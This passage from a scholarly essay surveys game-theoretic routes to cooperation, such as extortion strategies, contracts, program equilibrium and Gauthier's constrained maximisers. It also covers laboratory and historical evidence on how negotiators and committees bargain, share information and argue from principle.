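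His best reply is to lend every night. If he keeps his machines to punish her, he loses 0.6 each time and cannot change the ratio. With tit-for-tat, she would lend with probability 1 after he had lent, and each would gain 1. If she lowered that probability to 1/2, he would gain nothing by lending, so she has to keep it above 1/2 to give him an incentive.

Press and Dyson's conclusion depends on whether he can influence her. If he only adjusts his play to raise his own score, he ends up lending every night. If he realises she could change her strategy, he faces an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. He may then refuse to lend for a while in the hope that she settles for less. She loses 1.2 for every 0.6 he loses by refusing, which gives him some leverage. But refusing achieves nothing if she has fixed her strategy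 and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch".

The extortioner is a pure bargainer who has found a way to commit herself. She responds to what her partner does and ignores any reason he might give for deserving an equal share. Yet he lends every night and she lends on four nights out of five, so to an observer who counted only how often they lend, this would look like fairly successful cooperation.

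Extortion does less well in larger groups. Two extortioners who meet get only 1 each, since neither lends first. Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies in this family usually do poorly in tournaments. Hilbe and colleagues report that in models where players copy whoever scores well, extortion cannot spread far within one population, although it can help more cooperative strategies emerge. It can last when members of two separate populations play each other and one population adapts more slowly, because slowness then works as a commitment.

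### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues classify strategies by what they guarantee against every possible opponent. A partner strategy is never the first to defect, and if its user gets less than the payoff for mutual cooperation, so does the opponent. In the lending game, nobody can therefore gain by holding a player who uses a partner strategy below 2. A competitive or rival strategy ensures that its user never gets less than the opponent.

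Grim is a partner strategy if δ is above 1/2, and with these payoffs so is tit-for-tat. A more forgiving partner strategy is to lend whenever the other player lent the night before, and with probability 1/5 when he did not. A player who keeps his machines once against this strategy gains 1 and, if there is another night, loses 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 on average, so the strategy needs δ to be above 5/8. In a long series, each night he keeps his machines reduces his payoff by 0.6 and his partner's by 1.2. Her loss is twice his, which is the reverse of extortion, but he still has no reason to stop lending. Two players who both use this strategy also recover from accidents.

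If future rounds count for less than present ones, a rival must never be the first to cooperate, because an opponent who always defected would then stay ahead. Two rivals therefore defect forever. Without discounting, one early loss doesn't affect the long-run average payoff, so a strategy can be both a partner and a rival. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) lists tit-for-tat as an example, as long as nobody makes mistakes.

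The name "partner" describes a pattern of payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues write that a partner strategy appeals to the other player's self-interest to further one's own, and a pure bargainer who expects many more rounds can adopt it for that purpose. A rival may not be self-interested in the usual sense, since he gives up points to stay ahead.

### Contracts and mediators

Parties who meet only once cannot threaten to retaliate in later meetings, but they can change the consequences of their choices beforehand. Hilbe and colleagues note that binding commitments made in advance can give a single game results like those of the folk theorem for repeated games.

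Suppose the two heads sign a contract under which anyone who keeps his machines pays the other an amount f. If one lends and the other keeps, the keeper gets 3 − f and the lender gets f. If both keep, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. When the other head lends, lending gives 2 and keeping gives 3 − f. When the other keeps, lending gives f and keeping gives 1. So if f is more than 1, each head does best to lend whatever the other does, and neither needs to trust the other. With a payment of 1.5, for example, a head who keeps his machines while the other lends gets 1.5 instead of the 2 he would get by lending.

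A contract needs someone who can find out who kept the machines and collect the payment. It also leaves room for hard bargaining over the terms. If it takes effect only when both have signed, the head of speech recognition can refuse to sign unless the head of forecasting first pays him 0.9. She then ends with 1.1 and he with 2.9. Without the contract she would have had 1, so a pure bargainer in her place would pay if she believed this was his final offer.

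A mediator can produce cooperation without fines. This mediator acts for the parties, whereas the one in the previous section's models collected reports. Each department head may give the mediator control of the department's machines for the night. If both do, the mediator lends both sets. If only one does, the mediator does not lend that department's machines.

| Forecasting's payoff, speech recognition's payoff | Speech recognition delegates | Speech recognition lends | Speech recognition keeps |
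|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Forecasting lends** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Forecasting keeps** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than keeping the machines, and it is better if the other head also delegates. If both delegate, a head who kept the machines instead would get 1 rather than 2, so this is an equilibrium. But if one head expects the other to keep them, delegating and keeping both give 1, so mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The mediator therefore gives a weaker incentive than the right contract, which makes lending the better choice whatever the other head does.

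### Programs that read one another

In program equilibrium, a version that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each party submits a computer program to play on its behalf. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes the game as one in which each program receives the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives a simple example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both heads submit it, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot keeps its machines, and the head who switched gets at most 1. So neither can gain by switching, even though the game is played only once.

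This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one party writes the rule in C++ and the other writes the same rule in Python, the programs will defect against each other. There are two main ways around the problem.

One is for a program to cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise to simulate its opponent's play against it and copy the opponent's move. When the program meets a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the others copy it. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average if ε is 0.1, while one that always cooperates gets 2. As long as ε is below 1/2, the opponent's payoff rises with its chance of cooperating.

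The other way is to reason about the code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) does this with the logic of provability. A program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs do not get stuck waiting for each other, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can also prove the statement. Here, the system can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead both programs to cooperate, so it can also prove that they both cooperate. The 2016 paper on Löb's theorem extends the argument to programs with limited time to search, which do not need to have the same code.

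Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for these games too, so programs can sustain unequal outcomes as well as equal ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that any equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium when programs play it, because each party can submit a program that plays its part regardless of the other's code. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium. The method also works only if the submitted program is the one that actually acts, which is easier to guarantee for software than for people. Researchers have since tested similar mechanisms on language models.

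Reading the other side's code gives a party more tactical information than any negotiator could expect to have. A program that cooperates after simulating its opponent does so because of a prediction, which need not involve whether the opponent deserves the help.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people can do something similar by having the right character. He contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who always chooses whatever serves him best at the time, with a constrained maximiser, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who share her disposition, even when she could gain by breaking them. Gauthier's argument starts from self-interest alone. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility a person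 can attain in practice, and once someone has it, it is also rational to act on it towards others who share it.

It works only if others can detect the disposition to some extent. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, which means that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she wrongly trusts him with probability q and he exploits her, and otherwise both defect. With the payoffs of the lending game, the expected results are

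constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq.

A constrained maximiser does better than a straightforward maximiser if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is her chance of achieving cooperation when she meets another constrained maximiser, q is her chance of being exploited when she meets a straightforward one, and r is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. If the two types are equally common, p must be more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the constrained maximiser gets 1.3 and the straightforward maximiser gets 1.2. If q rises to 0.3, they get 1.25 and 1.3 respectively, so a fairly small decline in her judgement reverses the result. The condition is much harder to meet where constrained maximisers are rare. If they make up one in ten of the population, p must be more than eleven times q.

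The obvious objection is that an agent would do better by appearing to have the disposition than by having it. Suppose a straightforward maximiser learns to look exactly like a constrained one. Constrained maximisers then trust him as often as they trust each other, and in the equally divided population he gets 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.8, against 1.3 for a genuine constrained maximiser. Gauthier's answer relies on people being translucent. If they cannot fake a disposition reliably, they may have to acquire it in order to show it. He adds that constrained maximisers have good reason to become better at spotting impostors. But impostors have just as good a reason to improve, and the argument does not establish which side will stay ahead. Programs that can read each other's code avoid this problem, because with perfect detection q is zero and the condition always holds.

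Critics also doubt that a disposition which was useful to acquire makes every act that follows from it rational. Suppose the constrained maximiser has already benefited from the other's lending and could now keep her own machines without anybody ever knowing. Being disposed to lend may have been the best policy, but lending tonight would lower her payoff by 1. Gauthier holds that the disposition does make lending rational. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (2009) takes him to conclude that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than make the choice that maximises one's utility.

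### Which routes need a cooperative party

Repetition, contracts, mediators and program equilibrium can all get pure bargainers to cooperate, and the thresholds at which cooperation stops paying off can help identify them. A pure bargainer who relies on Grim should stop lending when δ falls from 0.6 to 0.4. One who has signed a contract should stop when the payment he owes for defecting falls from 1.5 to 0.5, since he can then get 2.5 by keeping his machines while the other lends. Someone who keeps lending after such a change either has another motive or has not noticed the change. Stopping does not prove that someone is a pure bargainer, because a cooperative party may also stop if he now expects the other to defect.

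Gauthier's constrained maximiser is a harder case. She would lend in the last round to someone she recognised as another constrained maximiser, and she cares whether the terms are fair, so she might well reject an extortioner's offer that a pure bargainer would accept. Rawls thought reasonableness could not be derived from rationality, and Gauthier tries to derive something close to it. But he works out what is fair from what rational bargainers would agree to. A person with nothing to offer has no place in such an agreement, however good her reasons, whereas a cooperative party would still owe her an answer.

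None of these routes determines how the parties share what they gain. In the lopsided arrangement above, speech recognition kept its machines every third night and forecasting averaged only 4/3. Suppose the head of forecasting objects. If the head of speech recognition is a pure bargainer, he considers whether she would prefer to break off and get 1, decides that she would not, and carries on. A cooperative head has to give her a reason, such as that his machines need maintenance every third night, or else start lending on that night too. Both replies are compatible with equilibrium if another night is likely enough, so we cannot predict from equilibrium theory alone which one she will get.

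## Laboratory experiments with people

Psychologists and economists have studied in the laboratory how people respond to one another's positions. They give participants something to divide or decide, and vary what the participants want, know or earn.

Psychologists call a negotiator prosocial if he wants a good result for both sides, and egoistic if he cares only about his own. Some experimenters measure this motive beforehand, usually from how people choose to share points with a stranger. Others try to create it through instructions or pay. Pay makes it hard to tell a cooperative party from a pure bargainer, because anyone who earns a share of the joint result has a selfish reason to improve it. In *Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups*, Beersma and De Dreu had students negotiate a joint venture in groups of three, and gave some groups team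 incentives and others individual ones. The groups with team incentives reached more integrative agreements, which create more value for the parties together. Their members may have come to care about one another, but pure bargainers with the same incentives would also have looked for such agreements.

### Trading across issues

In the original budget talks, the two department heads had only one thing to divide. Suppose they must now divide both February's computing capacity and a support engineer's time. For forecasting, all of the capacity is worth 8 points and all of the engineer's time is worth 4. For speech recognition, the values are reversed. If they split both items equally, each department gets 6 points. If forecasting takes all of the capacity and speech recognition takes all of the engineer's time, each gets 8.

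To find this trade, at least one head has to learn what matters most to the other, but revealing these priorities can put a head at a disadvantage. Suppose the head of speech recognition says that he mainly wants the engineer, while the head of forecasting hides her own priorities. She can demand all the capacity and a quarter of the engineer's time, and present giving up the other three quarters as a painful concession. She then gets 8 + 1 = 9 and he gets 6, no more than if they had halved everything.

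De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000), in *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation*, combined 28 studies to test two theories of when negotiators achieve good joint outcomes. Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition holds that prosocial motives lead to better joint outcomes. Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's dual concern theory adds that the parties must also have high resistance to yielding, meaning that they are reluctant to give up their own aims. The evidence favoured dual concern theory. Prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and achieved higher joint outcomes than egoistic ones, but only when resistance to yielding was high or the original study gave no indication of it.

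The example shows why resistance could matter. Two considerate heads who give way easily may halve both items and be satisfied with 6 each. If each refuses to accept less than 7, they have to trade instead, because every agreement that gives both of them at least 7 requires forecasting's share of the capacity to exceed its share of the engineer by at least 50 percentage points. Two egoists with the same minimum need the same trade, but they are more likely to argue over each item and keep their priorities to themselves. The result fits Rawls's view that people need ends of their own as well as a willingness to be fair.

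How people reach agreement also differs with their motives. In O'Connor (1997), *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, cooperative pairs settled by exchanging information, while individualistic pairs shared little. Exchanging information was also associated with understanding the other side's interests more accurately, but only in cooperative pairs. On issues where both sides actually wanted the same thing, first offers largely determined the outcome. *Social Motives in Negotiation* compared prosocial, egoistic and mixed pairs in a simulated employment negotiation. Egoistic pairs could also achieve high joint gains. In all three types, the pairs that did so had increased their exchange of information about priorities and become less contentious.

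Negotiators can find trades that benefit both sides even when they have little trust in each other. A meta-analysis by Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) found that frequent offers covering several issues at once predict joint gains, even after allowing for how much information the parties share. In their second study, senior managers with little trust made such offers more often than those with a lot. The managers who also considered the issues as a whole, instead of one at a time, understood the other side better and achieved higher joint gains.

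The department heads could use the same method. Suppose the head of forecasting offers a choice of two packages, each worth 7 points to her. In one she gets three quarters of the capacity and a quarter of the engineer, and in the other she gets half of the capacity and three quarters of the engineer. The first leaves the head of speech recognition with 7 points and the second leaves him with only 4. When he picks the first, she learns his priorities without either of them disclosing anything. She has treated his choice purely as tactical information, yet together they gain 2 points more than if they had halved both items. High joint gains are therefore weak evidence that negotiators have answered each other's claims.

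### When the deciding facts are spread among the group

Groups can fail to pool what they know even when nobody gains by hiding it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave 228 psychology students descriptions of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad. The students read their descriptions alone and then chose a candidate in groups of four.

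Of the 18 groups that received all the information, 83 per cent chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read about all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and these two differed from person to person. In one version, each member also saw all of B's good points and only one of his bad points. A group could still have reconstructed the full picture if everyone had mentioned their two facts in favour of A, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose him. This arrangement is now called a hidden profile, and researchers have since given it to AI agents as well.

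Discussion made the initial bias worse. In the version that favoured B, support for him rose from 61 per cent of members before the discussion to 75 per cent afterwards, and support for A fell from 25 to 20 per cent. This happened even though the experimenters had told everybody that other members might hold different information. In another version, they split the initial support between B and C because they expected groups that disagreed at the start to examine the choice more thoroughly. These groups did no better. The seven groups that chose A all included at least two members who had preferred him from the beginning.

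These students had no stake in the outcome, so self-interest cannot explain why they failed to pool the facts. Stasser and Titus argue that a fact four people know is more likely to come up than a fact only one knows, and that people tend to recall and mention whatever supports the candidate they already prefer. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists information overload as a further cause. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found the same preference for shared facts when groups of three had to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the unshared facts they discussed. An observer who sees a committee member leave out something important should therefore consider whether the member forgot it before suspecting that they withheld it deliberately.

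To study strategy, experimenters have to compare groups whose members have different reasons to share information. *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera, 2009) compared cooperating and competing groups of three. Competitors withheld more of the facts that only they knew, but not significantly more of the facts that everybody had. They were also more reluctant to abandon their first preference and made worse decisions. Their decisions were worse because they did not use information that contradicted their preferences, not because they withheld facts. In a second experiment, which repeated these findings, mistrust predicted how competitors shared and used information.

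A competitor who ignores contrary facts may be refusing to answer a claim, or he may doubt that the facts are true. Such doubt would be sensible for any self-interested listener hearing from a biased speaker. Toma and Butera's results on mistrust suggest that it was at least part of the reason competitors ignored the facts.

### Who conceals and who lies

The disclosure test is whether a party will reveal a fact that it could safely and profitably keep to itself. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010), in *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do when sharing*, came close to this with a game in which people pool information for a common decision but may gain individually by keeping some back. Participants could reveal, withhold or falsify each item. Some items were private and others known to the whole group, and some mattered more to the decision than others. In three experiments, prosocial people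 consistently revealed their private and important information honestly, while selfish people concealed it or even lied about it.

It matters whether an item is private, because others can correct a false statement about something they also know. Selfish people misreported the facts that were worth hiding and that nobody else could check, as a pure bargainer should. If they had misreported everything alike, they might just have been careless.

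Cooperative people may also lie, so a lie does not always identify a pure bargainer. In *Social Motives and Strategic Misrepresentation in Social Decision Making* (Steinel and De Dreu, 2004), participants could give accurate information, inaccurate information or none about the payoffs to a decision maker whose choice would affect them both. They gave less accurate information and more false information to a competitive decision maker than to a cooperative one, and the difference was greater among prosocial participants than among selfish ones. A head of speech recognition who normally discloses everything might likewise mislead a colleague he expects to exploit him. With a competitive partner he may look much like an egoist, so an experimenter who wants to measure his disposition needs to see him deal with more than one kind of partner.

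### Talking before a vote

In the earlier product launch example, a keen manager does best to pretend that an unfavourable report was favourable when the decision must be unanimous. Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested such predictions in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* by varying whether members had common or conflicting interests, and whether a decision required a simple majority, two thirds of the votes or unanimity.

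Without discussion, groups decided differently under different voting rules, in the directions the theory predicts. When members could talk first, the voting rule made much less difference to what they decided, and decisions improved under every rule. Members sent messages to the whole group and consistently revealed their private information. The smaller effect of the voting rule is consistent with Gerardi and Yariv's equivalence result for rules short of unanimity. Their honesty is harder to reconcile with models in which members' interests conflict.

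People may be honest because they care about the others, or because they have not noticed that a lie would benefit them. Someone who has not worked out when the keen manager's lie helps and why it is safe will probably say what his report contains. Le Quement and Marcin (2020), in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, tried to separate the two explanations in committees whose members had different preferences. Their results fit a model in which people differ in how well they reason about strategy. If that is right, truthful talk in Goeree and Yariv's committees is weaker evidence of how members regard one another than it first appears, and members who understood the game better might tell the truth less often.

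### Giving after others have given

A selfish person's best choice is clearer in social dilemmas. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token while the group gained 0.6. Each member would end with 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everybody contributed everything, but someone who kept everything while the other three contributed everything would end with 44.

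Participants first decided how much to contribute without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A die roll selected one person in each group whose table would count, while the other three contributed what they had first decided. The selected person was thus in the position of someone who moves last and knows what the others have given. The group played only once, so nobody could gain a reputation or provoke retaliation, and a selfish person should have entered zero in all 21 rows.

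Of the 44 students, 13 did so. Another 22 gave more when the others gave more, which economists call conditional cooperation. Six roughly matched the others up to an average of 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three followed other patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and only 12 per cent of the entries in this group's tables exceeded what the others had given.

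This design removes future rounds, as the earlier test did, and also removes the fear of being the only one to contribute. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* explains that someone who gives out of plain altruism, or because giving feels good, should contribute the same amount whatever the others do, so the design rules out these motives as well. A conditional cooperator seems to respond to how the others have behaved, perhaps out of a sense of fairness.

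Some people may contribute more when others do, even if they don't care about the other players. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play a public-goods game with computers, which gained nothing from their contributions. Participants fell into the same types as they did with human partners, and how well they understood the game explained much of their behaviour. All of Fischbacher and colleagues' students had answered ten control questions correctly, but a person can calculate payoffs and still take the others' contributions as a hint about what to do. The share of true conditional cooperators may therefore be well below one half.

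Imperfect matching also explains why contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly. Suppose everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round. An average of 10 tokens becomes 8, then 6.4, then about 5, although no one has become more selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good*, concluded that this wish to give a little less than others drives the decline. People who give nothing speed it up. By the tenth round, the group might show hardly any cooperation even if most members would still match a generous partner.

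### Future rounds and promises

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette tested how the prospect of future rounds affects cooperation. Students at New York University played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. After every round, the game continued with a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4. A player earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session.

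The formula for permanent defection gives thresholds of 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08 for these three rewards. With a reward of 32 and a continuation probability of 1/2, cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, and the students cooperated less as they gained experience. With a reward of 48 and a probability of 3/4, cooperation reached a high level. Between these two cases, cooperation often stayed low even though an equilibrium with full cooperation existed. For instance, with a reward of 32 and a probability of 3/4, the probability is just above the threshold, and a player who cooperates first risks getting 12 for a small possible gain.

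Most of this fits pure bargainers who learn which choices earn them more. The experiment shows how strongly cooperative play depends on the future, but it cannot show how many of the cooperators would also have answered a partner's objection.

Talking also raises cooperation, even when people aren't bound by what they say. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), a meta-analysis of 45 effect sizes, found that groups that could communicate cooperated on average about one standard deviation more than groups that could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was larger in bigger groups.

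A promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma does not change the payoffs, so a pure bargainer should break it and expect others to break theirs. The size of the effect of communication suggests that many people are not pure bargainers. They may dislike breaking their word, or they may be conditional cooperators, who contribute once they believe that others will. Neither explanation requires anyone to have given a good reason to cooperate. The stronger effect of meeting face to face could come from better arguments, but it could equally come from sympathy or from discomfort at letting down someone they have just met.

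### Small stakes and student participants

Fischbacher and colleagues' participants earned about $21 on average, which the experimenters considered a relatively high stake. Stasser and Titus's students took part for course credit, and no real office depended on their choice. Behaving decently requires little sacrifice under such conditions. In *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* (2008), Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser raised the stakes of a public goods game and found no significant change in contributions. But even their higher stakes were far below those of a wage agreement or a departmental budget.

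Most of the participants were students, who seldom negotiate for a living or answer to anyone for the result, though Yao and colleagues studied senior managers. Small samples also make the exact figures uncertain. With 44 people, an observed share of 50 per cent is compatible with a true share between about 35 and 65 per cent. De Dreu and colleagues found that results in their 28 studies varied with publication status, how the experimenters recruited participants, and how they treated pairs who reached no agreement. The direction of the findings on motives is therefore better established than their size. The finding that groups fail to pool unshared facts has held up across different tasks.

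### Varying power and reasons

Two tests remain, one that weakens the other side's power and one that changes the quality of its reasons. *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (Robert Forsythe and colleagues, 1994) reports a simple version of the first. It compares the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse the division, with a dictator game, in which the recipient has to take whatever the proposer gives. When they played for real money, proposers offered significantly more in the ultimatum game. The recipients' need and merit were the same in both games, so part of the generosity in the ultimatum game must have been a response to the recipient's power to refuse. Some dictators still gave money away. They may have thought a recipient was owed something, though no recipient had made a claim to them.

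In *Communication: Content or relationship?* (2008), Erik Mohlin and Magnus Johannesson ran a dictator game in which the recipient could write to the dictator but could not punish a refusal. Dictators gave more after reading such a message. They also gave more, though the increase was smaller, when the message came from someone who would not receive the money, so the content must have had some effect apart from any tie to the writer.

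This comes closest to showing that a person without power can influence another by what she says. But a message can work through pity or flattery as well as through a good argument. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving some dictators a strong reason for a larger share and others a weak one, in messages of equal warmth and length.

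## Observation of real committees and negotiations

Members of real committees choose their own arguments, whereas an experimenter can decide how good a case each participant has. Committee members also often have far more at stake. Researchers study them through transcripts and interviews, and sometimes by comparing behaviour before and after a rule change. Such records are good evidence of what people said to one another, but weaker evidence of why they said it.

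### Threats, warnings and principles

Elster compared the Federal Convention, which drafted the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, with the Assemblée Constituante, which drafted France's first constitution between 1789 and 1791. He chose constitution-makers because they work under opposing pressures. They make rules for an indefinite future, so others expect them to argue impartially, but they usually meet in a crisis, when the parties can make drastic threats.

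At Philadelphia, the small states wanted the same number of votes in the Senate as the large ones. On 30 June, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would "find some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". He added that he did not mean to intimidate anybody and was only describing a natural consequence. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania took this as a threat and replied on 5 July that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would, and the gallows would finish the sword's work. Another delegate then explained that Morris had only mentioned the probable results of anarchy. Bedford also softened his position, saying that the small states would not invite foreign powers in, but that those powers might find it in their interest to come.

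Both men had presented a threat as a warning. In Elster's terms, a threat is a statement about what the speaker will do, and a warning is about what will happen whatever he does. Threats are hard to make credible, because a threat that has to be carried out has already failed, and carrying it out usually harms the speaker. A warning is a claim of fact, and although listeners may suspect that the speaker controls the event he predicts, they can't rule out that he knows something they don't. A warning also sounds like part of an argument, so the speaker avoids the disapproval that openly using power would bring.

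In July 1789, when the king was gathering troops around Versailles, the Comte de Mirabeau, a leading deputy in the French assembly, warned that the soldiers might forget the contract that made them soldiers and remember that nature had made them men. This was formally a prediction, but Elster thinks that nobody could have missed the threat in it, and that Mirabeau may have helped to make the troops unreliable by telling the king in public that they were. The king agreed to withdraw them after the fall of the Bastille.

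Some parties can make threats but not warnings. A union leader can say that his members are too angry for him to prevent a strike, but an employer can hardly present a lockout as beyond his control. Elster therefore sees no reason to expect fairer results when parties replace threats with warnings. He adds that a leader who stirs up his followers to make a warning true may be unable to calm them afterwards.

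Elster takes his example of an appeal to principle from the debate on new states in the West. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to limit their number so that they could never outvote the Atlantic states. Roger Sherman of Connecticut defended a fair rule by appealing to interest, answering that the delegates' own children and grandchildren might live in the new states. George Mason of Virginia had argued from principle. He conceded that new states might harm Atlantic interests, but held that they must be "treated as equals, and subjected to no degrading discrimination". The Convention did not adopt Gerry's limit.

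Elster considers Mason's appeal genuine, but Mason's words are also consistent with regional self-interest. Virginia still included Kentucky at the time, and many delegates expected the new western states to side with the South.

### How a speaker's principles constrain him

Elster expects even purely self-interested speakers to reach less one-sided results when they have to sound impartial, an effect he calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Suppose rich citizens want only property owners to vote. Like the Yale officials who adopted geographical diversity, they need a criterion that fits their interest less exactly, such as a literacy requirement. This still excludes many of the poor but admits those who can read, so the rich give up part of what they wanted in order to look impartial.

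A neutral-looking criterion can still produce a very unfair result. Elster notes that at various times Americans also used literacy requirements to keep Black and Catholic citizens out of politics. Anyone who can choose the criterion can use this method, including an AI agent that proposes a neutral-looking test favouring itself.

A speaker also has to keep to the principle afterwards. If the head of speech recognition wins his 56 per cent with the number-of-users formula and forecasting then gains many users, he can't easily drop the formula without admitting why he chose it. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* quotes Elster's observation that people who pick their normative arguments "à la carte" often seem insincere.

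Elster points out that this pressure is limited, because speakers need to be consistent to seem sincere but not to persuade. A member with no stake in the decision may find an argument convincing even while knowing that the speaker is self-interested and argued the opposite last month.

Sometimes each side can also defend its own interest with an impartial principle. In the dispute over the Senate, James Madison of Virginia, a large state, called any departure from proportional representation "unjust" because it treated citizens unequally. John Dickinson of Delaware, a small state, called it "unfair" to leave some states with no representation.

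Principles can also make agreement harder. If both sides have publicly committed to incompatible principles, neither can retreat without embarrassment. For this reason Elster claims only that strategic arguing tends to be more equitable than bargaining, not that it is more efficient. He reasons that the powerful cannot use their full strength when they argue, though he admits that this is speculative. His claim also assumes that unequal bargaining power is mostly undeserved. If a strong party has earned its advantage, having to sound impartial may leave it with less than it deserves.

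### Coding what people say

Elster chose his episodes, and another reader of the same debates might have chosen others. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing categories in advance and classifying each utterance. Katharina Holzinger did this in *Bargaining through Arguing* (2004), using transcripts from a mediation over a waste-management plan in the German district of Neuss. She drew on speech-act theory, which treats an utterance as an action, such as asserting, demanding or promising.

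Suppose an environmental group tells the district that its estimate of future waste is too high. A coder would classify this assertion as arguing. If the group then offers to drop its objections in return for a smaller incinerator, the coder would classify the offer as bargaining. But the assertion may have supported the offer, since a lower estimate of waste justifies a smaller plant.

Holzinger found both arguing and bargaining in the negotiations and concluded that whole meetings can't be sorted into one or the other. As her title suggests, people with conflicting interests argue while bargaining. A high proportion of arguing is therefore poor evidence that the parties are cooperative. The district should check its estimate if the group's point is sound, but the group may have raised it only because it helped their case.

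The Discourse Quality Index measures how well people argue. Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) and tried it on a debate in the British House of Commons. Coders look at each speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done. They record whether the speaker could talk without interruption, how fully he justified the demand, and whether he appealed to the common good or to the interests of a group. They also record how respectfully he treated other groups, their demands and counterarguments, and whether he offered a compromise.

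A speaker scores 0 for justification if they give no reason, 1 if they give a reason without explaining how it supports the demand, 2 if they give one complete justification, and 3 if they give two or more. The head of forecasting scores 0 if she says only that she needs 60 per cent. She scores 2 if she explains why the March contract requires that much, even if she invented the contract.

Although the index leaves out sincerity, its codes for respect come close to capturing the difference between treating a statement as a claim and treating it as tactical information, because they record whether a speaker responds to what others have said. A speaker who ignores a counterargument has not answered it, whatever his motive, but a pure bargainer can politely acknowledge an objection, or even praise it, without giving it any weight in his decision.

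Jürg Steiner and colleagues applied the index to parliamentary debates in several countries in *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2004). Speakers tended to be more respectful in second chambers, on less polarised issues and in systems where parties share power, such as Switzerland's. They were also more respectful behind closed doors, but in public they gave fuller justifications and appealed more often to the common good. Many of the differences were modest. Institutions could produce these differences by making members more willing to listen, or by changing what members gain from what they say. For example, a politician who needs other parties' votes has a selfish reason to be polite to them.

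The same book examined whether better debate led to different decisions, using records from the German committee that resolves disputes between the two chambers of parliament. Better debates more often ended in unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. Whether a decision helped the worst-off seemed to depend mainly on which parties held the majority. This is some evidence against Elster's expectation that argument makes outcomes more equitable, though the committee met in private, where he expects less pressure to sound impartial. The link with unanimity is also hard to interpret, because members may debate more respectfully when they already nearly agree.

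### Committees in the European Union

Researchers have argued about whether national officials on European Union committees stop bargaining for their governments. Much of the dispute concerns committees of member-state representatives that supervise how the European Commission, the EU's executive, implements legislation. Some of these committees' decisions favour one country's industry over another's.

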